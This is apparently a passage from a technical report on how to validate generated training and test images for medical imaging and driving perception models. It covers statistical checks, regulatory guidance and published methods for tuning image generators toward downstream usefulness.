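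Testing every option on the final test set can make luck look like a gain. Suppose generated images have no effect, and a developer tries 20 combinations of settings. If each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the 20 will look, on average, about 0.019 better than it really is, which would be worth publishing if the gain were real.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends keeping test data separate from development and processing it only in ways that match real use. A developer who removes blurred X-rays from the training set should therefore keep blurred X-rays in the test set, unless the finished product would reject them.

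### Compare with the right alternatives

Adding generated images usually lengthens training. With 10,000 real images and 50 images per training step, one pass through the data takes 200 steps. Adding 10,000 generated images doubles that to 400. If both models make 30 passes, the model trained only on real images trains for 6,000 steps and the other for 12,000. For an equal training budget, the real-only model would need 60 passes.

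Too many passes through a small dataset can also harm a model. The developer should therefore save both the real-only model and the model given generated images at several points up to the full budget, then use the tuning group to pick the best version of each.

Longer training is only one of the explanations that a developer needs to rule out:

| Comparison model's training data | Explanation it tests |
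|---|---|
| Real images, with as many training steps | The gain came from longer training |
| Real images plus cropped, rotated or otherwise altered copies | Ordinary augmentation would have helped as much |
| Real images, with the rare findings repeated | The gain came from showing rare findings more often |
| Real images plus the outside images that trained the generator, if available | The outside data would have helped without a generator |

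These comparisons can change the conclusion, as Zeng and colleagues' equal-budget comparison did for two earlier driving generators.

### Vary the share and repeat the training

Testing only one ratio of generated to real images can make generated images look helpful or harmful when another ratio would show the opposite. In the bird experiment in *SAGE*, generated images helped at one ratio and hurt at another. A developer might try 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 generated images per real one, keeping the number of real images constant. Keeping the total constant would instead test whether generated images can replace real ones.

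Repeating the comparison with a quarter, half and all of the real images also shows whether the generator's benefit shrinks as real data grows. If it shrinks quickly, collecting another thousand X-rays may be a better use of money.

Each result needs several training runs, because a model's score depends partly on its random starting weights and the order of its training images. Suppose five real-only runs have an average AUROC of 0.850, five runs with generated images average 0.856, and the standard deviation within each set is 0.006. The standard error of the difference is

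$$0.006\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx 0.0038$$

The gain of 0.006 is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The same gain over 20 runs each would be about 3.2 standard errors, which would be much stronger evidence.

Some of these runs should use a fresh batch of generated images, and ideally a newly trained generator, since an unusually good or bad batch affects every model trained on it. But more runs can't make up for a small test set. If the test set includes only 20 patients with a pneumothorax, the models from 100 training runs are still tested on the same 20 patients.

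### Report each group and test somewhere else

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse at an important task, as happened with bicycles in the Dream4Drive experiment. A pneumothorax study should report results for small and large cases separately. It should also report separately on patients who already have a chest drain, because a model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For each group, the developer should report sensitivity and false alarms at the threshold the product will use, as well as AUROC.

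The FDA recommends analysing subgroups because acceptable results in some can hide worse results in others. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results, because checking 20 groups in which nothing has changed will produce, on average, one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

Finally, the developer should test the model at another hospital or in another city. At the hospital that supplied its training data, a model could score well by learning that hospital's peculiarities. The FDA generally recommends test data from sites that did not contribute to development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For a model trained on generated images, these sites also should not have supplied data to train the generator.

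In driving, a developer could train on the Boston scenes in nuScenes and test on those from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Both sets were recorded with the same cameras in the same positions, so a test on another company's recordings would be more demanding.

### How many real cases are enough?

Suppose the model finds the pneumothorax in all 300 real positive cases in the test set. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but it could still miss some patients in use. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* cases is

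$$(1-p)^n$$

The highest miss rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model misses none of 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate, *p*, is 0.0099, or about 1%. A model that misses one patient in a hundred would therefore pass this test about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

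| Real positive cases, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 23 | 12% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The skin lesion tournament had 23 dermatofibromas in its test set, so a model that identified all of them could still have a true miss rate as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. With 300 cases, that upper limit would be 1% if the model missed none and about 1.6% if it missed one.

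About 3.3% of the X-rays that Ji and colleagues used for their classifier showed a pneumothorax. At that rate, finding 300 positive cases takes about 9,000 X-rays, and finding 3,000 takes about 92,000. The required number of positive cases applies separately to each group. If only 30 of the 300 cases are small pneumothoraces and the model detects all 30, its true miss rate for small ones could still be almost one in ten.

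The cases also have to be independent. If a car's camera records two frames a second, 300 images of cyclists could all show one person whom the car followed for two and a half minutes. The model's accuracy on those images would be very weak evidence of how well it detects other cyclists.

Showing that generated training images improved a model is harder still. Suppose the model trained only on real images misses 15 of the 300 cases and the model trained with generated images misses 9, so sensitivity rises from 95% to 97%. The two models might disagree on 14 cases, with the new model finding 10 of them and the old model finding the other 4. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. A developer would need more cases to be confident that the generated images helped.

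### Why generated test cases can't fill the gap

A developer with only 300 real images of pneumothorax could generate 3,000 more to test a model. If the model detected the pneumothorax in all 3,000, its miss rate on the generator's images would probably be below 0.1%. But its miss rate on real patients could be higher by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated pneumothorax images.

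If 1% of real cases have an appearance that the generator never produces, the model could miss all of them and still get a perfect score on the generated images. To rule this out, the developer would have to compare the generated cases with real ones. A set of 300 real cases would contain about three with that appearance on average, and would have a 5% chance of containing none. The developer therefore needs more real cases to validate the generated test, even though the generated cases were meant to make up for a shortage of real ones.

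Using the same generator for training and testing makes the problem worse. The downstream model may have learned to rely on traces the generator leaves in its images, which would then help it in the test. Generated cases may also be too easy, as the generated trauma photographs seemed to be.

Generated test cases are more useful for finding failures. Cooke and colleagues used edited X-rays to expose false associations in four existing models. A developer could also move a pneumothorax to the other side or make it smaller and see when the model stops detecting it. Ordinary hospital images that differ in these ways also differ in the patient, the machine and the exposure.

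When the model fails on a generated image, an expert should first check whether the image is correct. If it is, the developer can look for real patients with the same feature and test the model on them. One convincing failure can be enough to justify that search. The model could still have undiscovered failures even after thousands of successes.

### A generated road that responds to the car

Another reason for driving developers to generate test scenes is that recorded video doesn't respond to the model under test. If the model decides to brake, the video continues as before, whereas a closed-loop simulation changes the view to reflect the braking.

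*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a diffusion-based video generator for this purpose. A driving model takes in camera images and outputs a path. A simulator called AlpaSim moves the car along that path and updates an abstract map of the lanes, traffic signs and boxes around road users. OmniDreams then generates the next camera images from this map, a text prompt and its own recent frames. The driving model receives the new images, and the cycle repeats.

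Its four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, about half a second of video, and the car's path is fixed during that time. A driving model that could normally react within a tenth of a second has to wait for the next set of images, which matters in a test of emergency braking.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares the OmniDreams simulator with NuRec, which builds a 3D copy of a recorded street. The researchers ran four driving models in both simulators on the same 501 scenes, for 20 seconds each, and counted collisions and departures from the road. The models ranked in the same order in both. According to the paper, this is direct evidence that the generator faithfully stands in for the real world when comparing driving models.

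This comparison is limited evidence because NuRec is itself a simulator, although it starts from real recordings, and nobody drove the four models on a road. Three of them were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The fourth was built from OmniDreams and ranked best there, but it also came first in NuRec, so its lead wasn't simply an advantage from being tested in its own generator.

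The researchers counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path, where NuRec is most accurate. A generator is most useful further from that path, after the car has swerved or moved into another lane. Video quality there, measured by FVD, declined much less with OmniDreams than with NuRec, but the ranking test doesn't show whether driving models behave realistically in those situations.

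Quality also declined during each run, with FVD rising from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A collision near the end of a run could therefore be a reaction to faulty images. A lighter decoder made the system faster, but it worsened FVD in a separate test from 24.8 to 45.4 and lowered a vehicle detector's average precision on the generated video from 0.400 to 0.376. A developer should validate the version that will run the tests, not only the one with the best images.

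A correct ranking doesn't provide an accident rate either. Runway, which tests robot-control models in a generative simulator, also claims only to rank them, not to predict their absolute success rates. The 501 scenes total only 2.8 hours of driving. Even if a model had no incidents in them and they were a fair sample of real traffic, the 95% upper confidence limit on its incident rate would still be about one per hour.

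OmniDreams can create situations that would be dangerous or impractical to stage, such as an unusual animal on the road. Adding the animal to the first image often caused visual faults, because the generator's input map had no box for it. The researchers therefore trained a version while randomly removing the boxes of moving road users, so that it learned to continue an object's motion from earlier frames. They show examples but don't measure how realistic the motion is.

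If the driving model fails to brake for an animal in a generated video, the developer can check the video and then repeat the test on a closed track with a dummy. If the model brakes, the developer has learned only how it responds to that video, and the model may still miss real animals.

### A scorecard for generated medical data

Developers also need to describe the generated dataset, so others can judge what went into a model. In *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) propose seven criteria for such descriptions. The researchers work at the FDA, but their scorecard is a research proposal, not an FDA requirement.

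| Criterion | What the developer checks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Whether generated data resembles patient data | FID |
| Coverage | Whether it has the variety of real patients, including new but plausible cases | Spread of the images' features |
| Constraint | Whether it respects anatomical and clinical limits | Share of images that break a rule |
| Completeness | Whether it includes the details needed for the task | Share of required fields present |
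| Compliance | Whether it meets privacy, format and legal rules | Risk of identifying a patient |
| Comprehension | Whether users can understand how the developer made it | Rating of the documentation |
| Consistency | Whether its quality holds across patient groups and over time | Difference between the best and worst group |

Zamzmi and colleagues consider congruence a necessary but insufficient first step. They show generated chest X-rays with pacemakers in impossible places and mammograms with several nipple-like structures, and warn that the usual scores can miss such errors. They therefore also recommend checking small areas, such as a lesion, separately from the whole image.

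The researchers recommend maximising coverage only within a range that keeps the data valid, because wildly unrealistic images can also be very varied.

Constraint checks depend on someone writing the right rules. A limit on the number of nipples would catch one of the faulty mammograms, but a generated X-ray that is labelled "pneumothorax" and doesn't show one would pass any check of general anatomy. To catch it, the developer would need another rule requiring each image to show the finding in its label.

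Completeness depends on the task. A set of X-rays labeled only "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" may be complete for a classifier, but a model that outlines the air also needs masks. For compliance, limits on the same privacy measure can differ between countries.

Generators tend to do worse than physics-based simulators on comprehension, because a simulator has explicit settings for tumour size or radiation dose, while what a generator has learned is spread over millions of numbers that are hard to interpret. Checking consistency means applying the other checks to each group, which would show, for example, whether a generator makes accurate X-rays of men but poor ones of women.

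A developer can combine several measures into one score per criterion. If real patient data scores between 80 and 85 for coverage, the developer might call a score of 80 or more good, 70 to 80 moderate and anything lower poor. Zamzmi and colleagues say that these limits should vary with the application, and recommend reporting the individual measures too, since a combined score could hide a poor result on one of them.

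The seven scores are part of a longer data card, which also has places for the results of training a model on the data, a study with expert readers, known biases, and a description of the real dataset used for comparison. These additions matter because the researchers didn't test whether datasets with better scores train better models. The scorecard can document a dataset and catch some faults early, but a developer still has to run the training experiment.

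### What regulators recommend and require

In a brief passage on synthetic data in its draft guidance, the FDA says manufacturers who use such data to support an application, whether for training or testing, should explain in full how they generated it and why it is fit for purpose. The passage sets no maximum share of generated images or minimum number of real test cases.

The guidance would not be binding even in its final version. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft and that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on regulating devices that contain generative AI. A classifier trained on generated X-rays raises different questions, because the generator stays with the developer and never processes a patient's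 scan.

The UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank, convened an expert group on synthetic data. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) present the group's conclusions, which are not official guidance, in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*. They focus on tables of patient data and exclude generated images, but suggest that some of the principles may inform later guidance on images.

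The group distinguishes four levels of reliance on synthetic data. At the first, a manufacturer adds synthetic data to a large real dataset. At the second, the manufacturer uses it to fill gaps, with the help of expert knowledge or models of biological processes. At the third, the manufacturer extends limited real data by generating more, and at the fourth, it relies mainly on synthetic data. Reliance should generally fall as the risk of the device rises, and evidence should rarely be purely synthetic.

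Reich and colleagues also recommend prioritising accuracy over privacy techniques that distort the data, and protecting patients by restricting access instead. A hospital that generates images to share them widely would struggle to apply this advice. Where synthetic data leaves some uncertainty, Reich and colleagues suggest that manufacturers collect more evidence after the device goes on sale. UK law already requires manufacturers to monitor devices on the market.

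The EU AI Act sets binding rules on training data, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, training, validation and test data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also consider where the data came from, how they labelled it, what gaps it has, and the setting in which the system will operate.

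Article 10's duties cover training data in general, so they presumably include generated images. An X-ray labelled "pneumothorax" that shows healthy lungs would be an error, and a training set with no faint cases might not be representative. Datasets can meet the standard in combination, which could help a developer who adds generated images to real ones.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices under this date. A device model already on sale by then is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design.

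The duties could still become narrower for medical devices. The same regulation allows the Commission to limit them where a product's own safety law gives equal protection. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's first annex, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Article 10 does not apply directly to products in that section. The law firm Taylor Wessing concluded from the political agreement of May 2026 that medical devices remain under the high-risk rules.

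The original AI Act already placed the EU's approval laws for motor vehicles in Section B, so Article 10 doesn't apply to cars directly. Carmakers also use voluntary standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a cyclist against a low sun, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. UN regulations, such as the one on automated lane keeping, are binding in the countries that apply them.

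## What would it mean to align a generator with real-world validity?

Aligning a generator with real-world validity would mean choosing its images by how much they reduce the harm from the trained perception system's mistakes. Existing methods use targets that are easier to measure, such as whether another model recognises the image, whether the image passes a doctor's checklist, or whether a detector's validation score rises. Several of these methods have improved results on real test images, but none of the studies below measured mistakes in a working hospital or on the road.

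### Three objectives

Let *G* be a generator, and let *f*<sub>G</sub> be the downstream model that results from training on real images plus images from *G*. A developer could tune *G* towards any of these objectives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Resemblance:}\quad&\min_G\ \text{distance}(G,\,D)\\[4pt]
\text{Validation error:}\quad&\min_G\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{error}\big(f_G(x_i),\,y_i\big)\\[4pt]
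\text{Harm in use:}\quad&\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim U}\big[\text{harm}\big(f_G(x),\,x,\,y\big)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

*D* is a sample of real images, and FID is one way to measure how far the generated images are from it. The validation error is an average over *n* real images *x*, each with a correct answer *y*. Harm in use is an average over *U*, the patients or roads the system will be used on, with each wrong decision weighted by the harm it causes.

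A generator that copies its training images matches real images perfectly but doesn't reduce the validation error of a model trained on its output. Crudely pasted objects, by contrast, look wrong but helped detectors in the shorter Dream4Drive training runs. Ktena and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their skin images "did not need to be perfect" because the aim was better diagnosis.

Lower validation error doesn't guarantee less harm either. Suppose two models read X-rays from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a pneumothorax. Model A misses 10 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so it makes 30 mistakes. Model B misses 4 and raises 60 false alarms, so it makes 64. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, A's total harm is 220 and B's is 140, so B is safer despite making more than twice as many mistakes.

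A developer can fix part of this problem without a generator, by lowering the threshold at which model A reports a pneumothorax. That won't help with a faint pneumothorax that the model scores below most healthy chests. Better training images could matter most for those cases.

The harm also depends on what people do with the output. If a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, many of the model's misses will do no damage. If the hospital uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a miss could delay treatment by hours.

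*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) proposes something close to the harm objective for driving. Cheng and colleagues judge synthetic images by whether tests on them reveal the safety problems that would occur in the real world, and tune the generator to reduce the mismatch. In their experiments, this strengthened the correlation between safety-critical errors on synthetic and real data. Their method is meant for testing, however, and training a detector on an image that exposes a known error won't necessarily teach it to avoid that error.

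### Four conditions for real-world validity

A developer tuning a generator can't calculate the harm that will occur in use, because it depends on future patients. The developer can, however, check four conditions that, if all met, would be good evidence of a reduction in harm. This report derives these conditions from studies in the field, and they are not an established standard.

Each label should correctly describe its image. Experts who haven't seen the prompts can test this by labeling a random sample of generated images mixed with real ones. If they agree with 90% of the labels on real X-rays and 70% on generated ones, the generator probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 points of disagreement on generated images, since 10 points would arise even with real images.

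The training data should also cover the conditions of use. Before generating anything, the developer can list the kinds of patients, scanners and levels of severity a medical system will encounter, or the road users, weather and light a driving system will encounter. Real and generated images together should include enough examples of each condition, and the downstream model should reach a minimum sensitivity on the real ones. A condition with no real examples fails this test, because nobody could check whether the generated versions are right.

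A generator should be tuned to a score that predicts how well models trained on its images perform on real cases. To test this, a developer can save five versions of the generator, rank them by the score, train a downstream model on images from each, and check whether the models rank in the same order on real cases that weren't used in the tuning. If they don't, raising the score further is unlikely to help. The best of these models also has to outperform a model trained only on real images, given equal training.

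Finally, real outcomes should confirm the benefit. The label on a test X-ray often records one radiologist's opinion or software's interpretation of a report, while the outcome is what happened to the patient, such as whether a later CT scan confirmed the collapsed lung or whether a missed one delayed treatment. A hospital could run models trained with and without generated images during normal care, without showing clinicians the results, and compare both models' predictions with what happened to the patients. A car company could run a new detector in its cars without letting it steer, and review the moments when it disagrees with the old one. This could take a very long time for rare accidents, so outcomes will usually confirm benefits in common situations first.

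### Tuning a surgical image generator with a downstream model

*Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis* (Venkatesh and Speidel, 2025) presents SAADi, a three-stage method that uses a downstream model to tune a generator of keyhole surgery images. Venkatesh and Speidel first train Stable Diffusion on real surgical images and generate a large pool of new ones. A selector, a model trained on real images to do the downstream task, then scores each generated image. Images that score above a threshold count as preferred and the rest as non-preferred.

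In the last stage, the researchers pair preferred images with non-preferred ones and adjust the generator to favour the preferred kind. They use a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique for learning from pairs in which one item is better. For each pair, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\beta(\Delta_p-\Delta_n)}}$$

Δ<sub>p</sub> is the change in the generator's squared denoising error on the preferred image, compared with the original generator. Δ<sub>n</sub> is the same change for the non-preferred image, and β scales the difference between the two. Before tuning, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If tuning lowers the error on the preferred image by 0.05 and raises it on the other by 0.03, a β of 10 gives a loss of 0.37. A generator that denoises a kind of image more accurately is more likely to produce it.

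This stage took about eight minutes on one processor, because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They then added as many generated images as there were real ones. The table shows average scores on real test images, with F1 for recognising organs and Dice for outlining organs and instruments.

| Task | Downstream model | Real only | Plus untuned generator | Plus SAADi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
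| Recognising organs, gynaecological surgery | ResNet-50 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| | ConvNeXt | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| | ViT | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Outlining, gallbladder removal | DeepLabV3 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| | SegFormer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| | UPerNet | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Outlining, hysterectomy | DeepLabV3 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| | SegFormer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| | UPerNet | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

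SAADi raised F1 by 4 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. The 9-point gain was for ViT, but the five organ scores listed for it average 0.30, which would make the gain 7 points. The improvement over the untuned generator is more informative because both sets contained the same number of generated images, so extra training can't explain the difference.

On the hysterectomy images, SAADi mainly kept synthetic data from making segmentation worse. Adding images from the untuned generator lowered DeepLabV3's Dice score for one instrument, a vessel sealer, from 0.90 to 0.48. Adding SAADi's images instead left the score at 0.90. The other gains on this dataset were small.

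Venkatesh and Speidel also ran a second round, using a model trained on real images and SAADi's images as the new selector. For gallbladder surgery, this raised the average Dice score by another two or three points. Adding more than three or four generated images per real one brought little further benefit, which they attribute to the limited variety of the original training data.

SAADi's selector measures whether it can recognise the organ in an image, not whether the image would help train another model. This helps remove mislabelled and blurred images, but a correctly labelled image of an oviduct half hidden behind an instrument could also fall below the threshold because it is difficult. Venkatesh and Speidel's main comparisons don't test discarding the non-preferred images without retuning the generator, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required retuning.

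### A proxy model and radiologists' ratings

An earlier attempt with chest X-rays, *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2024), was less successful. It used BiomedCLIP, a model that measures how well a medical image matches text, as a stand-in for the downstream model. It then trained the generator for another 9,000 steps on the 10% of generated X-rays that best matched the name of their disease.

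They tested this with 1% of the real training images from CheXpert, a large public collection. F1 averaged 0.209 with those real images alone and 0.290 after adding images from the retrained generator. But adding two images from the untuned generator per real one had already given 0.289, so the retraining seems to have added almost nothing. Using only the filtered images gave 0.258. The researchers suggest that filtering improved quality but reduced the amount and variety of data.

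They also asked four radiologists to rate the quality of about 200 sets of four generated images from 0 to 5, then used DPO to tune the generator on the ratings. In a pneumonia test with a tenth of the real data, F1 was 0.110 with real images alone, 0.146 with images from the untuned generator, and 0.118 with images from the tuned one. Tuning on the ratings apparently made the images less useful.

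With only two runs per setting, the differences could partly be due to chance. Prakash and colleagues blame the small number of radiologists. Another possible reason is that the radiologists rated overall quality, and a sharp, well-positioned X-ray can deserve a high rating even if its pneumonia is too obvious to improve the classifier much.

### A dermatologist's checklist

Asking about specific signs of disease worked better for skin photographs. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a dermatologist write a checklist for each of 20 skin conditions, covering the lesion's location, type, shape or size, colour and texture. The generator learned, for example, to draw lupus as a butterfly-shaped rash across the cheeks.

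The method starts with a real photograph of one condition, adds some noise, and denoises it towards another condition while keeping the body part the same. It makes two versions, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, marks each checklist item as met or not met. The version that meets more items becomes the preferred image for DPO. The researchers used 1,024 such pairs, although accuracy levelled off after about 512. Experts supervised the process but didn't have to rate every pair.

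They trained two classifiers on 3,100 real photographs, adding one generated image per real one:

| Training data | ResNet18 accuracy | DINOv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.3% | 49.9% |
| Plus images generated from text | 25.6% | 47.7% |
| Plus edited photographs, no feedback | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| Plus edited photographs, checklist feedback | 38.3% | 55.0% |

The often-quoted gain of 9 to 14 percentage points combines two experiments. ResNet18 gained 9 points over training on real photographs alone. DINOv2 gained 14 points when it had only 310 labelled photographs and the generator learned from another 310 unlabelled ones. With the full dataset, DINOv2 gained 5 points. Checklist feedback added about 7 points for ResNet18 and 4 for DINOv2, compared with the same editing method without feedback.

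The checklist's level of detail mattered. When the dermatologist's guidance was a single sentence per condition, ResNet18 gained only 3.5 points over real data. Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the share of generated images in each training batch based on results on the test photographs, which may slightly inflate the gains. Accuracy was stable across a range of shares, so this probably isn't the main reason for the gains.

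Medical experts then checked 200 generated images from each method. After checklist tuning, 55.5% met at least three of the five criteria, compared with 18.5% of the edited images without feedback and 2% of those generated from text. Nearly half of the best set still met two criteria or fewer, yet the set improved both classifiers, so training data can apparently help even when some of its labels are wrong. It would still be unwise to trust such a classifier on diseases that the generator depicts poorly, and a single accuracy figure over 20 conditions doesn't show which those are.

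*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* describes a study by Nagi and colleagues in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected finished images, without changing the generator. The approved images worked better than the full set, but comparing them with a random subset of the same size would help to separate the value of the doctors' judgement from the effect of adding fewer images. Doctors also have to review each new batch, whereas Wang and colleagues' tuned generator can keep producing images without another expert review, as long as its quality doesn't change.

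### Generating the objects that a detector misses

The SAADi and checklist methods improve how a generator depicts a case. *DriveDreamer-RSI*, from November 2026, describes a system that also chooses which cases to generate. In each round, the system identifies the 75 nuScenes validation scenes where the detector performs worst and lists up to four object categories that the detector handles worst in each. For each scene, it then picks 16 similar clips from the training data to edit.

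A GPT-6 model is the agent that edits each clip. It can change the weather or insert an object, check the result, and try again. A second model draws the object, and a third finds where it ended up. The system fits the 3D box to the drawn object instead of keeping the planned box, so the label is more likely to match the image. A video generator then turns the edited first frame into six-camera video.

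The feedback helps prevent false labels. When the agent had to plan all its edits in advance, the system accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions (about 9%) even though nothing in the target area had changed. Those insertions would have taught the detector to report objects that weren't there. With feedback, the agent tried another insertion after 431 of 520 failures, usually on the other side of the road.

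The table gives results for the detector StreamPETR on real validation scenes:

| Training data | Generated frames per real frame | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.8 | 48.6 |
| Plus a redrawn copy of the whole training set | 0.94 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Plus targeted scenes, first round | 0.17 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Plus targeted scenes, after three rounds | 0.48 | 46.0 | 55.7 |

The first targeted round raised mAP by 2.3 points more than redrawing the whole training set did, with less than a fifth as many generated frames. It also improved detection of bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, the three categories with the fewest real examples. Redrawing the training set made bicycle detection worse, and so did Panacea's scenes and the longest Dream4Drive run.

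From the second round on, the agent also received advice based on which earlier edits had worked and which had improved the detector. Between the first and third rounds, mAP rose by 1.8 points with this advice and by 0.9 points without it. Most of the total gain therefore came from the first round of targeting.

It is unclear how much of the gain over training on real data alone comes from the generated scenes. All the detectors trained for 24 epochs, but epochs that include generated frames are longer. In the paper's equations, each round also updates the detector from the previous round. If training did continue from one round to the next, the later detectors had several times as much training as the one trained only on real data.

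The choice of test scenes is a bigger problem. The researchers scored the detector on 150 scenes, including the 75 that guided each round. They never edited or trained on those 75, but the agent received images from them and also used validation results in its advice for later rounds. The experiment shows that a developer can improve a detector on known weak points, but testing whether the improvement extends to other scenes would require a separate set of drives.

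### Learning which images to use

A more direct way to reduce validation error is to calculate how each generated image affects it. This is a two-level optimisation problem, because one training process sits inside another:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi)$$

Here θ stands for the downstream model's weights, and φ for the settings of the generator or of a selector that decides how much each generated image counts in training. *L* is the error on the training or validation images. Solving the problem exactly would require training the downstream model to completion for every φ the developer tried.

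Researchers usually take a shortcut. They train the downstream model for one step, check how that step affected the validation error, and adjust φ accordingly:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta'\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{val}}(\theta')$$

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which an error rises fastest, and η and η′ set the size of each step. The shortcut favours images that help immediately, so it could give too little weight to an image of a faint pneumothorax that worsens the model's predictions now but would improve them later.

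Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, investigated why such selectors often perform poorly. When they trained a selector on raw images in small batches, the resulting classifier did no better than one trained on all the images.

Part of the reason is that a few images tend to end up with most of the weight. For each training image *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* measure how well the change it would make to the model agrees with the change that would improve the model on the validation images. The selector raises the image's weight if *a<sub>i</sub>* is above the batch's weighted average and lowers it if *a<sub>i</sub>* is below. Suppose three images start with equal weights and have values of 3, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the first image gains weight, the second stays the same and the third loses weight. That raises the average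 above 1, so the second image then loses weight too, even though its positive value means that it helps.

In practice the process stops before one image gets all the weight. But Du and colleagues found that a single image in a batch of 64 or 256 could get between a twentieth and a quarter of the total. If one image in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the batch is only as informative as about 14 equally weighted images. The signal-to-noise ratio of the selector's training signal falls to about a tenth of the classifier's.

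The researchers used larger batches to reduce the noise. They also gave the selector more useful information, such as where each image lies relative to the training and validation data. Neither change helped much alone, but together they raised performance by an average of 5.49% over training without selection and 2.89% over the best competing method, across 15 settings on four datasets.

Learned selection can therefore work, but it takes considerable care even when the images already exist. Tuning a generator this way would probably be harder, because a generator has far more parameters than a selector and each change affects every image it makes.

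### Exploiting the selector or the validation set

A generator tuned to produce images that pass a selector's threshold may learn the selector's mistakes. Suppose a selector recognises pneumothorax partly by the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Generated X-rays with drains will pass more often, so the tuned generator will draw more drains. A downstream model trained on these images will rely on the drain even more. Its validation score may rise, because many patients in the hospital's records had already been treated when they were X-rayed. But the model could miss pneumothorax in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

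Repeated rounds could make this worse if the new selector has learned from the generator's images, as in SAADi's second round. That round did improve results on real test images, so there is no sign of the problem there. DriveDreamer-RSI carries a different risk because its validation scenes are real but the system uses them repeatedly.

Developers can limit exploitation by using several selectors with different designs and having experts check the highest-scoring images. A separate final test also helps, but in the drain example it would need to include enough untreated patients. Otherwise, a generator could exploit the same weakness in the tuning and test data undetected.

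### Changing the downstream model

Images tuned to one downstream model may help another less. SAADi improved the average score of every model tested, but for gallbladder surgery the gain ranged from 2 points with DeepLabV3 to 10 with UPerNet. In the skin lesion tournament, the combined selection method helped Swin-B but not ResNet-50.

How well the images transfer to other models probably depends on what the tuning corrects. If it corrects a lupus rash drawn in the wrong place, any classifier should benefit. If it adds motorcycles because one detector misses them, another detector that already finds motorcycles will gain little.

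This objection is serious only for images meant for general release. A company that uses one detector in its cars can reasonably generate images that target that detector's weaknesses. It would have to look for weaknesses again when it replaces the detector, and shouldn't assume the old generated set is still useful.

### What experts can judge

A doctor can often tell whether an image shows the right disease, but has no obvious way to tell how much a neural network would learn from it. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), throat specialists distinguished real from generated images with an AUC of 0.507, barely better than guessing. But their difficulty was a poor guide to how many generated images the detector could use, since it performed best when those images added only 10% to the training set, both on data from the same source and on outside data.

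Experts can also judge the downstream model instead of the images. In *AURAD* (2025), three radiologists rated whether each disease outline drawn by a model trained with generated X-rays would help with diagnosis. This is closer to the system's purpose than judging the images, but an outline that a radiologist finds helpful may not change the diagnosis or the patient's treatment.

The contrast between the radiologists' quality ratings and the dermatologist's checklist suggests that experts contribute most when they answer narrow factual questions. This isn't proven, because the two studies also differed in the type of image, the number of comparisons and the generator.

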